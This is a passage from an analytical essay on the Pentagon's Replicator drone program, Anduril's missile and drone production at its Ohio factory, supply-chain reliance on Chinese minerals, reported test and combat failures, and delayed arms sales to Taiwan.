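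Secrecy also made commercial planning harder. Schimpf had praised the Air Force at the hearing for asking how it would operate with 1,000 or 2,000 uncrewed fighter aircraft, because investors can use a number like that to decide where to put their money. The Pentagon gave a headline number for Replicator but didn't say how many of each system it wanted, so a supplier of motors or batteries would have struggled to judge how much to expand. Some potential industry partners called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing."

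Others had predicted trouble. At a House Armed Services Committee (2023) hearing on Replicator in October 2023, the military analyst Bill Greenwalt testified that the Pentagon's buying system could meet the proposed timetable only in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budget rules. Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped build DIU, said in Conversations with Tyler's *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War* that Hicks had announced Replicator outside the budget cycle, so officials had to take money from other programs. He thought the direction was right but the scale much too small, at less than 1 percent of what the Pentagon spends on procurement.

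### How small was the budget?

Schimpf made a similar complaint to George in January 2025. He said that between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the defense budget went to "the types of things we're working on," and that even 2 percent would put the country in a "wildly different world." The defense budget was then about $850 billion, so 0.1 to 0.2 percent would be $850 million to $1.7 billion a year, and 2 percent would be $17 billion. Replicator's planned $500 million a year was about 0.06 percent of the budget.

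He gave no source or exact definition for his estimate, and the share depends heavily on what is counted. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026, the first after his estimate, included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. That was 1.4 percent of the $961.6 billion total, at least seven times the share he gave. Some of the difference is real growth, but the $13.4 billion also covered remotely piloted aircraft, which can be large and expensive, so much of it may have been for things Schimpf would not count. The two figures therefore do not show a sevenfold increase in a single year.

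### Where the work went

In January 2025, Robertson was already describing Replicator's prospects as uncertain in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. Under the new administration, the Pentagon kept Replicator's aim but moved the original effort to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body under US Special Operations Command. A second phase, Replicator 2, had begun in September 2024 to defend against small drones. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave its resources to another new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which made its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

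Larger changes followed. On July 1, 2026, the Pentagon put all its unmanned and autonomous systems under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary (Seapower, *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). This took authority away from the armed services (Scanlon, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, 2026). On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin work on October 1, 2027, if Congress passes the necessary legislation.

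Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test ways to link troops with companies and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. DIU director Owen West and Navy SEAL Max Strasiser lead the team. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports no budget for the team or the command. Jenkins had told Congress in 2023 that he was undecided about this kind of decentralization, because commanders in the field know what they need but several of them might pay separately for the same services.

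### Did the Pentagon take Schimpf's advice?

Hicks announced Replicator before Schimpf testified, so his testimony can't have inspired it. Jenkins and several members of Congress also wanted much the same things as Schimpf. His advice can still be compared with the later decisions.

The Pentagon came closest to Schimpf's approach in choosing existing products over long research programs. It did much less to concentrate its spending. By August 2024 it had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, with more than 50 major subcontracts, according to *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024). Thirty is not far below the 40 investments Schimpf had complained about. If $1 billion were spread evenly, each effort would get about $33 million. The Pentagon may have spent most of the money on a few of them, but it has not published the breakdown.

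Replicator's funding was not large or very flexible. Some observers asked Congress for money that could be spent over more than one fiscal year. This fits what Schimpf wanted, though others might object that it would weaken Congress's control over spending.

The 2026 reorganization follows another of his recommendations more closely. He told George that the Pentagon should give capable leaders a budget, a target and the power to approve things, then hold them accountable for results. He thought the government had ten times as many people who could say no as people responsible for delivering. A single manager for all unmanned systems could reduce the number who can say no. But Schimpf also complained that the Pentagon responds to every failure by adding an office, and it has created several for drones since 2025. Each has to hire staff and settle its authority before it can buy much.

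Replicator's shortfall fits Schimpf's warnings about thin, scattered funding. It also fits Jenkins's warning, if some of the systems were not ready to build in quantity. Spending more money on fewer systems would have helped if funding was the problem, but if the systems weren't ready, it might have bought thousands of drones that didn't work.

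## Can American companies build enough of these systems, and do they work?

Schimpf's argument depends on factories that can make weapons by the thousand, and he thinks most American weapons factories can't. He told Lux Capital that the country makes "artisanal products," often by hand, and rarely updates the process or brings in new suppliers. He told George that some parts take four years to arrive.

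### A missile made like a bathtub

Schimpf's main example of a better method is the Barracuda, Anduril's low-cost cruise missile. Engineers designed it from the start to be easy to assemble. Its outer body is made by hot pressing, the process used for acrylic bathtubs. Its fuel tank is made by rotational molding, a process also used for toys, in which a hollow mold turns in an oven until melted plastic coats the inside. Schimpf says assembling a Barracuda takes roughly 95 percent fewer tools, though he didn't name the missile he was comparing it with.

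Many civilian factories can make parts for these weapons. Schimpf estimates that Anduril uses maybe 5 percent of its suppliers' capacity, so they could make at most 20 times as much for it in a war. That assumes they would drop every other customer and that no other weapons company would want the same factories. The estimate also applies best to the simplest parts. A bathtub factory can press more missile bodies, but it can't make engines, warheads or guidance systems. If engine makers could only double their output, Anduril could finish only twice as many missiles.

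Other countries may also be able to build the missile. Jennings (2026), in *Poland to build Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in agreement with Anduril Industries*, reports that a Polish aircraft maintenance company agreed in July 2026 to make one version. The agreement will be better evidence once the company has produced some missiles.

### What the Pentagon plans to buy

In May 2026, Anduril announced an agreement to supply the US Army with at least 3,000 ground-launched Barracudas over three years, starting with 1,000 in 2027, according to Army Times (2026). The missile can fly more than 500 nautical miles (about 575 miles) and carries a 100-pound payload, slightly lighter than the warhead Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend for drones that attack ships.

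The agreement is less firm than "at least 3,000" suggests. The Pentagon will first buy missiles to test from Anduril and three competitors, and production contracts may follow if the missiles do well, as Army Recognition explains. The Pentagon wants more than 10,000 missiles from the four companies together. It did not disclose a price, according to ARY News' *Pentagon strikes agreements with defense firms on containerized missiles*.

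A second agreement, in July, covers air-launched versions. Airforce Technology reports that the Pentagon intends to buy up to 8,000 missiles a year, divided among several versions and manufacturers, so Anduril's share could be much smaller. The deals run for up to seven years, with fixed prices and minimum quantities, but Congress still has to fund them and the Pentagon has to sign individual contracts (Quwa's *Pentagon Signs Multiyear FAMM Framework Deals with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5* (2026)). If both happen, suppliers will get much of the certainty that Lockheed Martin's Jim Taiclet asked Congress for in 2023.

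Even 8,000 missiles a year is only about 150 a week. American forces fired more than 200 Tomahawks a week at Iran, and a Tomahawk carries a much larger warhead. In a war that intense, the military would therefore rely mostly on missiles it already had.

Prices are easier to find for smaller weapons. The US Marine Corps is paying $23.9 million for more than 600 Bolt-Ms, an Anduril drone that fits in a backpack, according to DroneXL. That is just under $40,000 each, if the contract covers nothing else. The larger LUCAS does a different job, but it costs somewhat less and carries a warhead about 13 times as heavy as the Bolt-M's three-pound warhead.

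### Arsenal-1

Anduril plans to make many of its products at Arsenal-1, a $1 billion factory complex near Columbus, Ohio. Schimpf expects Anduril to make very different weapons in ten years, so he wants a factory that can easily switch products. In March 2026, visitors found 22 movable workstations, about 30 workers and no robots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Schimpf told Semafor that labor is often a small part of a product's cost, so robotic assembly lines don't yet make sense.

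The factory's first product is the Fury, a jet drone that flies alongside crewed fighters. Stassis (2026), in *Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, reports that work began on March 23 and the first Fury came off the line on July 27. Anduril initially aims to build 50 a year. It says the factory could make up to 12 a month with three shifts (Donaldson (2026), in *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*).

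Anduril's pace in building the first Fury makes the lower target plausible. The aircraft passed through 22 stations in 18 weeks, or about six days per station. If every station had an aircraft and worked at that pace, the line would finish roughly 60 a year. Anduril would need enough workers, parts and orders to keep every station busy. The Air Force chose the Fury for production in June, according to IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility*, but in March it had not said how many it would buy.

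Anduril has hired faster than planned. The factory had more than 300 employees in October, up from about 140 in July, according to J News Network's *Anduril's Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). Anduril had expected 250 by the end of the year. The company did not say in its October announcement how many aircraft the factory had built, so the public evidence of output is still the single Fury from July. Anduril also expected to start making Barracudas and its reusable Roadrunner interceptor drones there by the end of 2026.

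Making 150 Furies a year would be a high rate for a military aircraft. Anduril's Christian Brose said in testimony published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP that the United States planned to produce only a few dozen stealth fighters in fiscal 2023. But the thousands of systems Schimpf argues for would have to come from smaller products.

Ohio is paying for part of this expansion. Donaldson reports $310 million in grants and more than $450 million in possible tax credits through 2055, while Anduril has committed $910 million. Anduril is building before it receives orders, as Schimpf says weapons companies should, but taxpayers share the risk.

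### Chinese parts and minerals

China doesn't publish how many military drones and missiles it makes, so exact comparisons are impossible. Its civilian industry gives a rough idea of how many it could make. One Chinese company, DJI, makes most of the world's small civilian drones, and Semafor notes that off-the-shelf Chinese drones helped Ukraine resist the Russian invasion. If Schimpf is right that civilian factories can quickly switch to making weapons, China probably has more reserve capacity than the United States for building drones, as it does for ships.

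He also told George that Russia, despite heavy sanctions, was making more munitions than all of NATO. He gave no source, but if Russia can do that, China's far larger industry could presumably make many more.

American companies also depend on China for some of what goes into their weapons. At the 2023 House hearing, Schimpf talked about removing Chinese parts. By June 2026, he was also worrying about the materials inside the parts. Lazarus reports that he told a conference Anduril was looking at "how do we secure supply of germanium years out," and pointed to China's hold on rare-earth magnets and copper film. A drone may need germanium for its infrared camera lenses, rare-earth magnets for its electric motors, and copper film for its batteries and circuit boards.

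Schimpf's wording suggests that Anduril had not yet secured the germanium. Buying it years ahead would protect Anduril from a sudden cutoff, but the stock would eventually run out unless someone outside China mined and refined more.

Using commercial parts does not solve this problem and could make it worse. Anduril says 94 percent of the Fury's components are commercially available, which means other companies can buy them too. That figure doesn't show where the parts or their materials come from, and a motor from an American supplier may still contain a Chinese magnet.

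Luckey (2026), in *Defense revolution is underway*, says Anduril added more than 15 Taiwanese businesses to its supply chain in a year, including makers of motors, batteries, optics and electronics. These suppliers could reduce Anduril's dependence on China in peacetime, but in a war over Taiwan, a blockade could cut the company off from them just as it needed to produce more.

### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

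Two reports in late November 2025 raised doubts about whether Anduril's products worked: The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) and a Reuters investigation, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarizes both.

| System | Setting | Reported failures | Stage |
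|---|---|---|---|
| Fury | Before a planned test flight in California, August 2025 | One damaged engine | Development |
| Interceptor drone | Oregon, August 2025 | One crash, which started a 22-acre fire | Development |
| Drone boats using Lattice | Exercise, May 2025 | More than a dozen boats stopped | Testing several systems together |
| Ghost X | US Army exercise in Germany, January 2025 | One crash after a rotor fault | Trial by troops |
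| Altius | US Air Force tests in Florida, November 2025 | Two crashes, one from 8,000 feet | Testing a drone already delivered abroad |
| Altius and Ghost | Combat in Ukraine | Crashes, missed targets and trouble with jamming, with no public total | After delivery |

Failures in development are the least worrying, because the frequent testing that Schimpf wants will inevitably produce some. The Fury made its first flight in October 2025, two months after the engine damage, and fired an inert missile at a simulated target in July 2026. The drone boats had to be towed ashore, but Anduril says it fixed the software fault before testing resumed, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

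The failures in Ukraine are more serious because soldiers were relying on the drones. Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones there in 2023, according to Reuters. Ukrainian forces reportedly stopped using most of them, though Garfinkle notes that Anduril says Ukraine still uses the Altius. Anduril acknowledged that the Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent, or one hit for every seven to ten drones.

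Schimpf admitted to Garfinkle that the Altius, which was designed to be launched from aircraft, did not match Ukraine's needs, and that Ukraine was better off with something cheap that troops could launch from the ground. If the war were to start a year later, he said, Anduril would send the Barracuda first. His answer explains why the Altius was a poor fit, but not why it struggled with jamming. The jamming problem matters for his wider argument because he says autonomous drones can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

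The Florida crashes are harder to classify because they happened in tests about two years after Anduril had sent the Altius to war. The company called the reported incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours, according to DroneXL (2025). Anduril gave no success rate. The share of launched drones that hit their intended targets would be more useful than flight hours, because a drone that destroys itself on its target has to work only once.

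Schimpf told Semafor that companies like Anduril should expect attacks from established contractors, which he said were "gonna fight dirty." Competitors do have a motive to spread bad stories, but his complaint does not answer the evidence of failures. Reuters interviewed over a dozen people, including military officials, former Anduril employees and people who used drones at the front in Ukraine, and Anduril confirmed several of the failures.

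### Contracts and combat in 2026

The Pentagon kept buying from Anduril after these reports. In March 2026, the U.S. Army (2026) combined more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements with the company into one contract, which mainly makes buying easier. The contract allows up to $20 billion in purchases over ten years, but DroneXL reports that it included no initial funding. Despite the Altius's failures, the Pentagon had also announced a contract worth up to $50 million for more testing and training support for the drone, according to Mid Bay News.

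Anduril's air-defense systems also went to the Middle East during the Iran war. This deployment is a stronger sign of trust than a test contract, because American bases were in danger. But there are no public figures for how many drones or missiles the systems stopped.

Philip Clark, a partner at the investment firm Thrive, which backs Anduril, said the company must show results in tests and combat and has so far done so "in small ways" (Garfinkle (2026), in *Brian Schimpf has been quietly running Anduril since its earliest days*). His caution carries some weight because an investor has reason to be generous.

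### Deliveries to Taiwan

Taiwan is a useful test of whether American companies can deliver weapons before a war. In November 2024, Schimpf told Lux Capital that Taiwan had been asking for Stingers, small anti-aircraft missiles, for five years and that they still weren't arriving. Anduril has delivered some weapons faster. Taiwan's army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, according to Reuters. That is barely enough for one of the 100-drone raids that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe.

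By late 2024, China had sanctioned Anduril and several of its executives. Schimpf said the sanctions "really came out of supplying loitering munitions and arms to Taiwan" and took them as a sign that the company was doing something right. China sanctioned Luckey in December 2025. The personal penalties probably matter little to people with no business in China. Losing access to Chinese parts or minerals would hurt Anduril more, which gives it another reason to find other suppliers.

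Washington has also held up weapons for Taiwan. A $14 billion arms package has been waiting for President Trump's approval for months, and after meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, Trump called it a "very good negotiating chip." In September, Luckey said the delay was "definitely affecting the business" but would not say which Anduril products were involved, according to The Korea Herald's *US defense firm Anduril says Taiwan arms sale delay affects business* (2026). ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reports that the package was still on hold on September 29.

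Even if the Arsenal-1 factory met every production target, Taiwan would still have to wait for weapons that the president had not approved. Making American designs in Taiwan would not fully avoid the need for approval, because Washington also controls exports of weapons technology.

China's control of minerals may partly explain the delay. Luckey said some of Trump's advisers were warning about the consequences for American consumers if the sale went ahead, and The Korea Herald cites China's control of rare earths as an example of its leverage. If those warnings are influencing Trump, new sources of rare earths would help Taiwan both by letting American companies build more weapons and by reducing China's power to stop Washington from sending them.
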